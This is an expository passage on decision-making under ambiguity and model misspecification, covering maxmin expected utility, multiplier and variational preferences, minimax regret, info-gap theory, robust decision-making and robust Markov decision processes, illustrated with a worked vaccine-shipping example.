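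The proof constructs the set C from the preferences. For constant acts, certainty independence is ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility function. Each act is as good as some constant act, and that constant act's utility is its score. Certainty independence then implies that adding a fixed amount to an act's utility in every state adds the same amount to its score, and that multiplying all its utilities by a positive number multiplies its score by that number. Uncertainty aversion implies that a half-and-half mixture of two acts scores at least the average of the two acts' scores. A separation theorem from geometry then shows that each act has a distribution under which its expected utility equals its score and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's score. These distributions make up the set C, and each act's score is its lowest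 expected utility over C.

This theorem is about consistency and does not tell an agent which set to use. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that the set in the theorem is purely subjective, with no formal connection to any information the agent has. An agent with a hundred temperature logs and an agent with none could satisfy the axioms with the same set. Nehring (2016) makes the related complaint that in theories that start from preferences, ambiguity aversion tends to obscure ambiguity itself. If an agent acts as though spoilage might be as high as 0.7, we cannot tell from its choices whether it has poor evidence or just a cautious temperament. The difference matters to the agent's designer because better records would fix poor evidence but not a cautious temperament.

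One can avoid this by treating the set as an input. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) does so, in a setting that Gajdos and colleagues had studied earlier. The agent ranks pairs, each made up of an act and a finite set of distributions. Under one axiom, enlarging the set never makes an act more attractive. Under another, an act paired with a set is at least as good as the same act paired with some single distribution from that set. The first axiom implies that the act is worth no more than it is under the worst distribution in the set, and the second implies that it is worth no less, so the two values are equal. The remaining axioms make the agent an expected utility maximiser whenever the set has one member.

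In this version, the caution comes from the first axiom. Someone who thinks that a favourable possibility should sometimes compensate for an unfavourable one will reject that axiom, and the theorem doesn't show that they are wrong. The same objection applies to Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. They connect their result to Wald's criterion rather than to Savage's proposal to minimise the largest regret, which is supported by a different set of axioms. Their theorem also concerns a single choice, and an agent that follows the rule may reverse its plans when new information arrives.

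### A price on distance

A credal set has a sharp boundary. If the set runs from 0.05 to 0.7, the agent gives full weight to a spoilage probability of 0.70 and ignores one of 0.71. Raising the upper end from 0.63 to 0.64 changes the agent's choice from splitting to replacing, although nobody could say what evidence puts 0.64 in the set but leaves 0.65 out.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, drawing on control engineering, replaced the edge with a price. Their multiplier rule starts from a nominal model p, allows every alternative q, and adds a charge that rises with the alternative's KL divergence from p:

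V(a) = min over q of ( E_q[u(a)] + θ × KL(q‖p) ).

The number θ is the penalty per unit of divergence and is unrelated to the model parameters in the earlier examples. The larger θ is, the closer an alternative must be to p to lower the score, and the more the agent trusts its model. Boundedly rational agents use a similar penalty for departing from a base policy.

The minimum has a closed form:

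V(a) = −θ × log E_p[ exp(−u(a)/θ) ].

The derivation uses a tilted distribution q\*, which multiplies each state's nominal probability by exp(−u/θ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If Z is E_p[exp(−u/θ)], the expression to minimise equals θ × KL(q‖q\*) − θ × log Z. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the worst case and −θ × log Z is the score. Watson and Holmes obtain the same tilted distribution for losses. Tilting makes bad states more probable and good states less probable, but keeps the nominal model's proportions among states with equal utility.

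With a nominal spoilage probability of 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Price θ | Ship | Split | Replace | Worst-case spoilage probability (ship / split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **84.1** | 67.9 | 40 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| 20 | 44.9 | **57.0** | 40 | 0.94 / 0.63 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 31.5 | **40** | above 0.99 / above 0.99 |

The agent ships when θ is above about 32, replaces when it is below about 8.7, and splits in between.

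Hansen and Sargent also use a version with a boundary, in which the agent takes the worst case over all distributions within a fixed divergence, or radius, of p. Watson and Holmes show that for any one act, each radius corresponds to one penalty per unit of divergence, but the correspondence differs between acts. At a penalty of 20, the worst-case spoilage probability is 1.96 units from the nominal model when the agent scores shipping and only 0.84 units when it scores splitting, because shipping loses more from each extra point of spoilage. With one radius for all acts, the agent ships up to a radius of about 0.64, splits from there to 0.85, and replaces beyond that. Splitting is best over only this narrow range of radii, although it is best over a wide range of penalties.

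The variance of the utilities helps to explain this. When θ is large, the multiplier score is close to the act's nominal expected utility minus its variance divided by 2θ. The multiplier rule therefore favours acts whose results vary less, even if their expected utility is somewhat lower. Under the nominal model, the variance is 900 for shipping and about 272 for splitting. At θ = 100 the approximation gives 85.5 for shipping and 68.1 for splitting, close to the true scores, but at θ = 20 it gives 67.5 for shipping, which is far too high.

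This closely resembles ordinary risk aversion. The closed form ranks acts in the same order as the nominal expectation of −exp(−u/θ), so an agent that fully trusted the nominal 0.1 but had a more cautious utility function would make all the same choices about the vaccine. The two agents differ only when offered a lottery with known odds, where the agent that distrusts its model of spoilage uses u unchanged and the agent that is simply more risk averse is still cautious.

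For the same reason, the multiplier rule with one nominal model cannot explain Ellsberg's urn. If the nominal model gives each colour a probability of one third, and the penalty applies to every departure from it, a bet on red and a bet on black have the same score at any θ. The agent cannot represent that it knows the share of red balls but not the share of black ones.

### What the two rules have in common

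The multiplier rule and maxmin expected utility are both special cases of what Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006 as variational preferences:

V(a) = min over q of ( E_q[u(a)] + c(q) ).

The penalty c(q) is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. Under maxmin expected utility, it is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. Under the multiplier rule, it is θ × KL(q‖p).

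To cover both, the axioms cannot include certainty independence. Suppose the vaccine agent uses θ = 20 and its choice will take effect only with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the clinics get fresh stock worth 40, whatever the agent chose. Cutting the stakes to a fifth has the same effect as multiplying θ by five. The agent therefore ships (48.8 against 45.6 for splitting), although it splits when its choice is certain to take effect. Certainty independence rules out this reversal, because the only change is that each act is mixed with the same constant.

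*A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains why Maccheroni and his coauthors allow it. When the constant makes up nearly all of the mixture, hardly any ambiguity remains, so an agent might reasonably stop worrying about it. Their weaker axiom keeps the proportions fixed. If an agent prefers one act to another when each is mixed with 80% of the same constant, it must keep that preference when a different constant is used. The vaccine agent satisfies this axiom. It would still ship in the same lottery whether the alternative stock were worth 10 or 90.

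### Doubting which model is right, and doubting them all

A policymaker with several climate models may not know which is best, and may also suspect that all of them are wrong. Maxmin expected utility over the models handles the first problem, and the multiplier rule with a single model handles the second. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine the two rules.

They divide distributions into two classes. Structured models are those the agent has a substantive reason to consider, such as a scientific theory. Every other distribution is unstructured, and the agent uses it only to find out how much it could lose if its structured models are wrong. If Q is the set of structured models, the criterion with KL divergence is

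V(a) = min over q of ( E_q[u(a)] + θ × min over p in Q of KL(q‖p) ).

An unstructured distribution therefore pays for its distance from the nearest structured model. Swapping the order of the two minimisations gives a simpler recipe, which is to compute the multiplier score from each structured model and take the lowest:

V(a) = min over p in Q of ( −θ × log E_p[ exp(−u(a)/θ) ] ).

Suppose the vaccine agent has two structured models. Under one, the cooling unit works as the manufacturer claims and 10% of lots spoil. Under the other, the unit is ageing and 30% spoil.

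| Structured models | Price θ | Ship | Split | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no distrust | **90** | 69.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | no distrust | **70** | 58.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44.9 | **57.0** | 40 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 23.8 | **41.3** | 40 |

The agent still ships when its only doubt is which of the two models holds, but not when it distrusts both. With both kinds of doubt, splitting is only barely better than replacing.

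Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two preferences. The first is a cautious judgement that may leave some acts unranked. It ranks act f at least as high as act g if f's score is at least as high starting from every structured model. The second preference governs the agent's choices and must rank all acts. A consistency axiom requires it to follow the first preference wherever the first ranks two acts. A caution axiom requires the agent to take a sure consequence over an uncertain act unless the first preference ranks the act at least as high. The caution axiom produces the minimum over structured models.

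In the example, the agent needs caution only to compare shipping with replacing, since shipping is better starting from 0.1 (44.9 against 40) and worse starting from 0.3 (23.8 against 40). Splitting beats both from either starting point, so the agent splits without assuming the worst about which structured model holds, though it still has to assume θ = 20.

As θ grows without limit, the criterion becomes maxmin expected utility, which ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the structured models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent that uses this rule misspecification neutral. Such an agent may know that all its models are wrong, but this does not affect its choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that an agent whose choices satisfy certainty independence must be misspecification neutral. Gilboa and Schmeidler chose that axiom because it seemed easy to accept,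 but it excludes any concern about misspecification, at least if one reads the set as the agent's list of theories.

One could read the credal set differently, since a maxmin agent can add 0.7 to it merely as a margin for error, without any theory of why 70% of lots should spoil. The disagreement would then be about whether such a distribution should count as much as the agent's considered theories or be discounted. Discounting seems better motivated, because the agent has weaker reasons for including 0.7 than for including 0.3. It also lets the agent use its theories where they agree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the agent still prefers to bet on the first. The agent therefore makes the same choices as Ellsberg's subjects when its structured models are all the possible mixtures of black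 and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. The multiplier rule alone couldn't explain those choices.

With KL divergence, adding averages of the structured models to the list doesn't change any act's score. For example, an agent with 0.1 and 0.3 on its list gets the same scores if it adds 0.2. Under some other measures of distance, adding these averages can lower an act's score.

The published version of the theory also allows criteria less extreme than the minimum over Q, including some that give the agent a prior over its structured models. If the vaccine agent thought its two models equally likely and averaged their multiplier scores, shipping would score 34.3, splitting 49.1, and replacing still 40. Splitting's lead over replacing would grow from about 1 to about 9, because the agent would no longer ignore the more favourable model.

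### How large the set, how high the price

None of these theorems determines the size of the credal set or the value of θ, and in the vaccine example the choice depends on that number. Erring toward a large set also has a drawback. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if an agent allows for too many ways its model could be wrong, the analysis may yield little of value.

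It helps to check first whether the choice depends on the exact upper limit on the spoilage probability. Shipping is best at any probability below 5/9, so the agent can ship without settling whether the right limit is 0.2 or 0.5. Watson and Holmes compare acts in pairs to find the smallest radius at which the act that is best under the nominal model becomes worse than another. They also apply simpler diagnostics to a fictitious public health problem from Baio and Dawid, which uses a model with 28 uncertain parameters to compare a vaccination programme with the status quo. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more and its worst cases are worse. Because the expected losses are so close, a small error in the model could change the decision.

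The natural source of limits for a credal set is a confidence region, such as the range from 0.14 to 0.40 for the forty tested lots. A confidence region covers only sampling error. If the tested lots came from cool weeks, the true rate during a heatwave could lie far outside that range, and testing more lots in cool weeks would not help. A confidence region is therefore a good way to choose structured models, but it offers little protection if all of them are wrong.

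A blunter device, which Watson and Holmes credit to James Berger and Mark Berliner, mixes the nominal model with contamination. With probability 1 − ε the model is right, and with probability ε some other distribution applies. If the agent allows any other distribution at all, the worst expected utility is

(1 − ε) × E_p[u(a)] + ε × (the act's lowest utility),

which is a weighted average of expected utility and Wald's maximin. The number ε is easier to think about than a radius, because it is the chance that the model is worthless. The vaccine agent ships until ε reaches about 0.51 and replaces once it exceeds about 0.60. An agent that gives its model an even chance of being worthless, and assumes that the lot has then certainly spoiled, still ships. That is a long way from extreme pessimism.

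Hansen and Sargent calibrate θ in the multiplier rule using detection-error probabilities. Suppose an observer with as much data as the agent compares the nominal model with the worst-case model for a given θ, and picks the one that makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is how often the observer picks the wrong model, averaged over the case where the nominal model is true and the case where the worst-case model is true. If this probability is near one half, the models are hard to tell apart with the available data, so it is reasonable to worry about the worst case. A probability near zero means that the agent would already have been able to detect the worst-case model from the data if it were true.

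For shipping at θ = 100, the worst-case spoilage probability is 0.23. After testing twenty lots, an observer would still confuse this with the nominal 0.1 about 21% of the time, so an agent with twenty records has some reason to take it seriously. At θ = 20 the worst-case probability is 0.94, which an observer would confuse with 0.1 only about 8% of the time after testing a single lot. An agent with twenty records consistent with the nominal model therefore could not defend θ = 20 this way. At θ = 100, it ships. Because the worst-case model depends on the act, anyone calibrating θ this way has to specify which act they are using.

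Watson and Holmes suggest a check for models too complicated for formulas. The agent represents its nominal model by a large number of equally weighted simulated cases, then reweights them according to the tilted distribution. If nearly all the weight ends up on a few very bad cases, the neighbourhood is too large and the rule has nearly become Wald's maximin. For example, if ten of 100 simulated lots have spoiled, those ten carry 23% of the weight when the agent evaluates shipping at θ = 100 and 94% at θ = 20. The check detects absurd settings, but it measures only how extreme the worst case is and doesn't measure its plausibility.

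The agent's choice can depend on how distance is measured as well as on the size of the penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the Gini index, which is half the nominal average of the squared proportional changes in probability. For small departures it nearly equals the KL divergence. With this index and a penalty of 20 per unit of distance, the score of each act in the vaccine example is exactly its nominal expected utility minus its variance divided by 40. Shipping scores 67.5 and splitting 62.7, so the agent ships, whereas with KL divergence and the same penalty it splits. Watson and Holmes argue for KL divergence by proving that it is the only divergence for which the worst-case distribution is the same whether the agent processes its data all at once or in successive batches. This is a good reason to prefer KL divergence when data arrive over time, but it matters little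 for a choice that an agent makes once.

If nobody ever tests the vaccine for potency, there is no sample from which to compute a confidence region. The detection-error probability is also one half for every alternative, so every value of θ passes the detection-error test. The agent's designer then has to choose θ by judgement, and with these utilities the agent splits for any θ between about 9 and 32.

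## Minimax regret and robustness to a target

The worst-case rules evaluate an act by its lowest possible expected utility. They don't distinguish between a bad result that a different choice would have prevented and one that no choice could have. For example, if the vaccine has spoiled, even the best act yields only 40. Leonard Savage proposed a rule that counts only the avoidable part of a bad result.

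### Savage's rule

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, compares each act with what the agent could have earned had it known the state. The agent works out each act's regret in every state, notes the largest, and chooses the act for which that figure is smallest. In symbols, it minimises, over acts a, the maximum over states s of

max over b of u(b(s)) − u(a(s)).

Savage preferred to call this quantity "loss", because "regret" suggests that the person eventually learns which choice was right, which the vaccine agent may never do.

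| Act | Regret if potent | Regret if spoiled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Split | 25 | 20 | **25** |
| Replace | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The agent splits, whereas Wald's maximin led it to replace, because maximin leaves out the 60 that the agent gives up by replacing a potent lot. Under maximin, the agent still replaced when better packaging raised the utility of shipping a spoiled lot to 39. Shipping would then have a largest regret of 1, so an agent that minimises its largest regret would ship.

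The agent can do slightly better by randomising. If it splits with probability 8/9 and ships with probability 1/9, its expected regret is 22.2 in both states. This figure is an average taken before the draw, and afterwards the agent either splits or ships. An agent that maximises expected utility has no such reason to randomise, since, as Savage points out, an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged.

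A planner who treats many people can divide them between two treatments instead of drawing lots. The economist Charles Manski worked out the division that minimises the largest regret in 2009, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates it. Suppose the average benefit of treatment A lies between L_A and U_A, that of B lies between L_B and U_B, and either could be better. The share that should get B is

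(U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ].

The vaccine agent could use this formula if utility rose in proportion to the share of stock shipped. Shipping the stock is worth between 0 and 100 and replacing it is worth exactly 40, so the agent would replace 40% of the stock, and its regret would be at most 24. If evidence narrowed the value of shipping to between 30 and 95, the agent would replace about 15%.

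Savage's main argument against maximin is that it can lead someone to ignore useful evidence. Suppose someone has a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another yields −1 in either case, while using it yields 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. A free test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away whatever the test shows, because trusting the test lowers the expected result for a defective ladder from −1 to −1.45. Minimax regret instead favors following the test over always throwing the ladder away. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Following the test therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, while always throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if it is sound.

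In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) reports the same contrast for medical trials. In common settings with balanced groups, minimising regret is nearly the same as choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial, whereas the maximin choice does not depend on the trial data.

However, Savage's rule does not use evidence about how probable the states are unless the problem includes that evidence as an observation. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it each have a largest regret of 1, so someone who follows the rule tosses a coin, although betting against obsolescence looked like a very sound investment. The vaccine agent likewise splits even if only one lot in a million spoils. Savage concluded that the rule could not be defended categorically. He found it acceptable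 mainly when the smallest achievable regret is small compared with what could go wrong under the alternatives, as it often is when a cheap observation is available.

### Regret over models instead of states

The vaccine agent can use its evidence by calculating regret for each spoilage probability in its credal set instead of for each state. An act's regret at a given probability is then the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best act's. For the set from 0.05 to 0.7, every act has its largest regret at one end of the range.

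| Act | Regret at 0.05 | Regret at 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Split | 22.75 | 3.5 | 22.75 |
| Replace | 55 | 0 | 55 |

With the same set of probabilities, maxmin expected utility led the agent to replace, but minimax regret leads it to ship. Shipping has a regret of only 10 at 0.7, while replacing has a regret of 55 at the other end of the set. The agent would keep shipping until the upper end of the set reached about 0.83. If the set ran from 0 to 1, the largest regrets would return to 40 for shipping, 25 for splitting and 60 for replacing, and the agent would split.

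Savage gave this calculation a second interpretation. Suppose several people share a utility function but disagree about the probabilities, and must choose one act together. His group rule picks the act that minimizes the largest loss any member expects under their own probabilities. If one adviser puts the spoilage rate at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.7, the first expects no loss from shipping and the second expects a loss of 10. Savage also saw that the rule was undemocratic, since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. Similarly, an agent that applies the rule to a set of models gives a far-fetched model in the set as much influence as a well-supported one.

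Theorists also use minimax expected regret, which *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes as an easy generalisation of Savage's rule to sets of distributions. The agent averages the state-by-state regrets under each model. Over the range 0.05 to 0.7, the largest averages are 28 for shipping, 24.75 for splitting and 57 for replacing, so the agent splits.

The version that ships compares the agent with someone who knows the spoilage rate but not the condition of the lot, while the version that splits compares it with someone who knows the condition. The first comparison seems fairer because nobody can test the lot. Better records could give the agent the spoilage rate, but nothing available to it would reveal the lot's condition.

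### When an unused option changes the choice

Suppose a laboratory offers to take the shipment because it needs spoiled vaccine to develop a test. Accepting the offer is worth 100 if the lot has spoiled and 0 if it is potent. If the agent does not randomise, it never accepts the offer, but having the offer available changes which of the other options it chooses.

| Act | Utility if potent / spoiled | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
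|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 / 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Split | 75 / 20 | **25** | 80 |
| Replace | 40 / 40 | 60 | **60** |
| Give to the laboratory | 0 / 100 | not available | 100 |

The offer changes the agent's choice from splitting to replacing. It raises the best possible result for a spoiled lot from 40 to 100, so the best result is 100 in both states. Every regret is then 100 minus the act's utility, and minimising the largest regret is the same as Wald's maximin. If the agent calculates regret over the models from 0.05 to 0.7, the offer still changes its choice, in this case from shipping to splitting.

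This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the ranking of existing options. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), such violations are very common when planners use regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that they never occur under maxmin expected utility, because an act's lowest expected utility doesn't depend on which other acts are available.

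The statistician Herman Chernoff made the objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Savage agreed that it would be absurd to ask a butcher for duck instead of chicken on learning that the shop also has geese. But he replied that nobody claims the rule picks the best act. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases where the agent's probabilities are too vague to define a best act. He also thought this kind of switch was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentioned goose.

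Manski defends the rule by asking what harm the violation does. If only one act minimises the largest regret, no other available act is at least as good in every state and better in some. But shipping, splitting and replacing all pass this weak test, so it doesn't explain why the laboratory's offer should decide among them. The test also depends on which acts count as available. If the agent may toss a coin between shipping and the laboratory, it can expect 50 in either state, which is better than replacing. Under Savage's rule, the agent then chooses the coin toss, so it may end up using the laboratory.

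A better defence is that only some added acts can affect the choice among the existing ones. *Maximin Safety* discusses an axiom under which an act that is never strictly the best in any state has no such effect. Adding a decoy that is worse than some existing option in every state therefore cannot manipulate an agent that minimises regret. To have an effect, an added act must raise the payoff a fully informed agent could get, as the laboratory's offer does. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. This fits the fact that, with a single known distribution, expected regret and expected utility rank acts in the same order whatever the menu.

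The objection still matters in practice, because a supplier of fresh vaccine could get the agent to replace the lot by persuading the laboratory to make its offer. The designer must also decide which options belong on the menu. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) examines whether the agent should still count opportunities it has already passed up. Suppose the laboratory withdrew its offer yesterday. The agent will replace the lot if it still counts that offer when it calculates regret, and split the lot if it doesn't. Shipping, splitting and replacing have the same consequences either way, so it is hard to see why the agent's choice among them should differ.

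### How much error a target can absorb

Another way to choose is to set a target and ask how wrong the model could be before each act misses it. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed this idea as info-gap decision theory. In *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), he calls the resulting choice rule robust satisficing and contrasts it with optimising, which picks the act that does best under the estimate. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for stopping a search at the first option that is good enough.

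An info-gap analysis needs three inputs:

- an estimate û of the unknown quantity,
- a family of sets U(α, û) around the estimate, which grow as the horizon of uncertainty α increases, and
- a target r\* that the result must reach.

The robustness of an act is the largest error it can absorb:

robustness(a) = the largest α ≥ 0 such that r(a, u) ≥ r\* for every u in U(α, û).

Here r(a, u) is the result of act a when the unknown quantity has the value u. The agent picks the act with the greatest robustness.

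In the vaccine example, the unknown quantity is the spoilage probability, estimated at 0.1, and the results are expected utilities. Shipping reaches a target of 50 as long as the probability is at most 0.5, so its robustness is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Splitting reaches that target only up to a probability of about 0.45, and replacing never reaches it.

| Target | Highest tolerable spoilage probability: ship | Split | Replace | Choice |
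|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | misses the target | Ship |
| 42 | 0.58 | 0.60 | misses the target | Split |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | any | Replace |

The agent ships for targets above about 44.4, splits for targets between 40 and 44.4, and replaces for targets of 40 or less. A higher target leaves less room for error. Shipping has an expected utility of 90 under the nominal model, so it has no robustness for a target of 90. More generally, results predicted from the agent's knowledge have no robustness to errors in that knowledge, according to a summary of the theory reproduced in a review by Sniedovich (2022).

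According to Ben-Haim (2012), robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets. In the vaccine example with a target of 42, splitting succeeds at every spoilage rate up to 0.60 and shipping at every rate up to 0.58. Splitting is therefore at least as likely as shipping to reach the target, whatever probabilities one assigns to the spoilage rates.

The target needs a justification, however. If the target is 41, replacing misses it by 1 and counts as a failure, so the agent splits, although splitting could yield as little as 20 if every lot has spoiled. The rule treats missing the target by 1 the same as missing it by 21. This makes sense for a bridge that must carry a certain load or a debt due on a certain day, but less sense for vaccine, where protecting nearly enough people is much better than protecting none.

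### The dispute over info-gap theory

In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich makes two main criticisms of the theory. He argues that its robustness model is a simple instance of Wald's maximin, and that the model measures robustness only around the estimate.

Robustness is connected to maximin through a game in which the agent chooses an act and a horizon α, and an opponent then picks any value within that horizon. The agent receives α if the act still reaches the target and nothing otherwise. The most the agent can guarantee with a given act is that act's robustness.

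Ben-Haim denies that this makes info-gap a worst-case analysis. Maximin looks for the worst result over everything that could happen, which may be unbounded, whereas an info-gap agent only needs an acceptable result. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes info-gap authors who add that their method is meant for cases where nobody knows how wrong the estimate can be, and so nobody can set the bounds that a worst-case analysis needs. They also argue that the worst-case choice may be unacceptable. For instance, with a target of 50 and a credal set from 0.05 to 0.7, a maxmin agent replaces the vaccine and is certain to miss the target, while an agent that ships reaches it at any rate up to 0.5.

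Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. A maxmin agent whose credal set allows spoilage rates up to 0.6 scores shipping at 40, splitting at 42 and replacing at 40, so it splits. An info-gap agent with a target of 42 also splits, and it tolerates spoilage rates up to exactly 0.6. The maxmin designer sets a limit on the error and derives the guaranteed result, and the info-gap designer does the reverse. But Ben-Haim's reply identifies a practical difference, because a designer may know what result is needed without knowing how wrong the model could be.

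The second criticism is more serious. Suppose the agent estimates that the temperature on the road will be 10 degrees, but it could be anything from −20 to 40. An insulated box keeps the vaccine good from 0 to 20 degrees. A powered cooler works over the whole range except between 18 and 19 degrees, where a thermostat fault switches it off. The box can tolerate an error of 10 degrees and the cooler only 8, so an info-gap agent picks the box, even though the box fails across two thirds of the possible range and the cooler fails across only one degree.

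Sniedovich (2012) considers it incautious to use such a local measure under severe uncertainty. Putting no upper limit on α doesn't answer his objection, because the search moves outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so the act's performance beyond that point doesn't affect the result. Stopping there is reasonable if the estimate is probably close. But info-gap theory is meant for cases where the estimate is little better than a guess, and in those cases the agent has no good reason to care more about 18 degrees than about 30.

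The vaccine choice does not have this problem. Shipping and splitting both get steadily worse as spoilage rises, so each has a single spoilage level above which it misses the target. Changing the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would reduce both acts' robustness by 0.2 and leave their order unchanged. Info-gap analysis is therefore safest where errors do harm in only one direction and larger errors in that direction never do less harm.

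### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Policy analysts, many at the RAND Corporation, have developed robust decision-making for cases where the parties cannot agree on a model or on probabilities. The procedure tests and improves a plan rather than selecting one by formula. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures and mark those in which it misses a target or has high regret compared with other plans. They then look for a simple description of those futures, revise the plan to deal with them, and run the simulations again.

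The Sacramento Area Council of Governments, a California planning body, tested its 2016 transportation plan this way. Analysts ran the plan through 10,000 modelled futures with different combinations of fuel prices, fuel efficiency, employment, zero-emission vehicles, customer behaviour and distances driven. A single forecast would have used one value for each of these.

The vaccine agent could do the same on a small scale. Suppose each lot has a 90% chance of spoiling if it goes through the faulty depot in a hot week, and a 10% chance otherwise. The agent doesn't know what share of lots go through the depot or what share of weeks are hot, but it assumes that the two are independent. If it simulates every combination of the two shares on an even grid, shipping is not the best act in about 11% of them.

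The next step, which analysts call scenario discovery, is to describe that 11% simply. The condition "both shares are above 70%" covers about three quarters of the futures in which shipping is the wrong act, and shipping is wrong in about 93% of the futures that meet the condition. The agent learns more from this condition than it would from a single upper limit on the spoilage rate. The condition suggests checking the weather forecast and the delivery routes. It also suggests an act that was not on the original list, sending lots around the faulty depot in hot weeks.

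Robust decision-making mainly contributes a way to add to the list of acts, which the other rules take as given. It still requires judgement. The 11% is a share of the simulated combinations, not a probability, and it would change if the agent tried a different range of values. Analysts also have to choose which quantities to vary. If the agent had never suspected the depot, it could have run 10,000 simulations without finding the problem.

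## Robust planning over many steps

So far the vaccine agent has made one decision about one lot. Suppose it also runs the refrigerated truck that delivers the vaccine, and decides every week whether to service the cooling unit. This week's choice affects the truck's condition next week, so a wrong estimate of how often the unit fails can do harm for a long time.

### Markov decision processes and their robust version

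The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the odds of the next state, whatever happened earlier. The agent sees the state and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

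E[ r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get when it starts there. The Bellman equation connects the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) × V(s′) ].

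The agent can solve it by starting from any guess at the values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Taking the best action in each state is then an optimal policy, and it needs neither memory nor randomisation.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by its return under the worst of them. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the main methods in 2005. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, restate the robust Bellman equation:

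V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) ].

The set 𝒫(s, a) contains the distributions that an imagined adversary may choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. (The adversary can also choose among rewards, which is one way to treat an uncertain objective.)

Suppose the truck earns a reward of 1 this week and γ is 0.9. Next week's state is worth 10 if the cooling unit still works and 0 if it has failed, and the nominal probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The value of running the truck is then

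1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 9.1.

Now let the adversary choose any distribution within a total-variation distance of 0.1, which means that it can move up to 0.1 of probability from some states to others. It moves the whole amount from "works" to "failed", and the value drops:

1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 8.2.

A KL divergence of about 0.044 would allow the same shift. For a KL set of radius δ, the agent doesn't have to search through distributions, because the minimum equals the largest value, over positive numbers λ, of

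−λ × log E_p[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λ × δ.

The first term is the multiplier rule's score with λ in place of θ, so each step requires only a search over one number.

The adversary lowers the value by only about 10% here because the future value of 10 was given. If the agent has to calculate that value itself, the loss compounds. Suppose a working truck faces the same odds every week and a failed one never earns anything again. Without an adversary, a working truck is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. With the adversary, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57, which is 32% less.

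This can change the policy. If weekly servicing costs 0.55 and guarantees that the unit keeps working, a serviced truck earns 0.45 a week and is worth 4.5. An agent that trusts the nominal model skips the service because it values an unserviced truck at 5.26, while the robust agent values one at only 3.57 and pays for the service.

### Why the adversary gets to choose separately each time

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses a distribution separately at each state and action, so any allowed distribution at one can occur together with any allowed distribution at another. The worst case from next week onwards then doesn't depend on what happened this week, so the agent can work backwards from later values to earlier ones.

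According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the general problem without some assumption of this kind is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, so nobody expects a method that solves all large cases quickly. The problem also no longer has a contracting Bellman equation.

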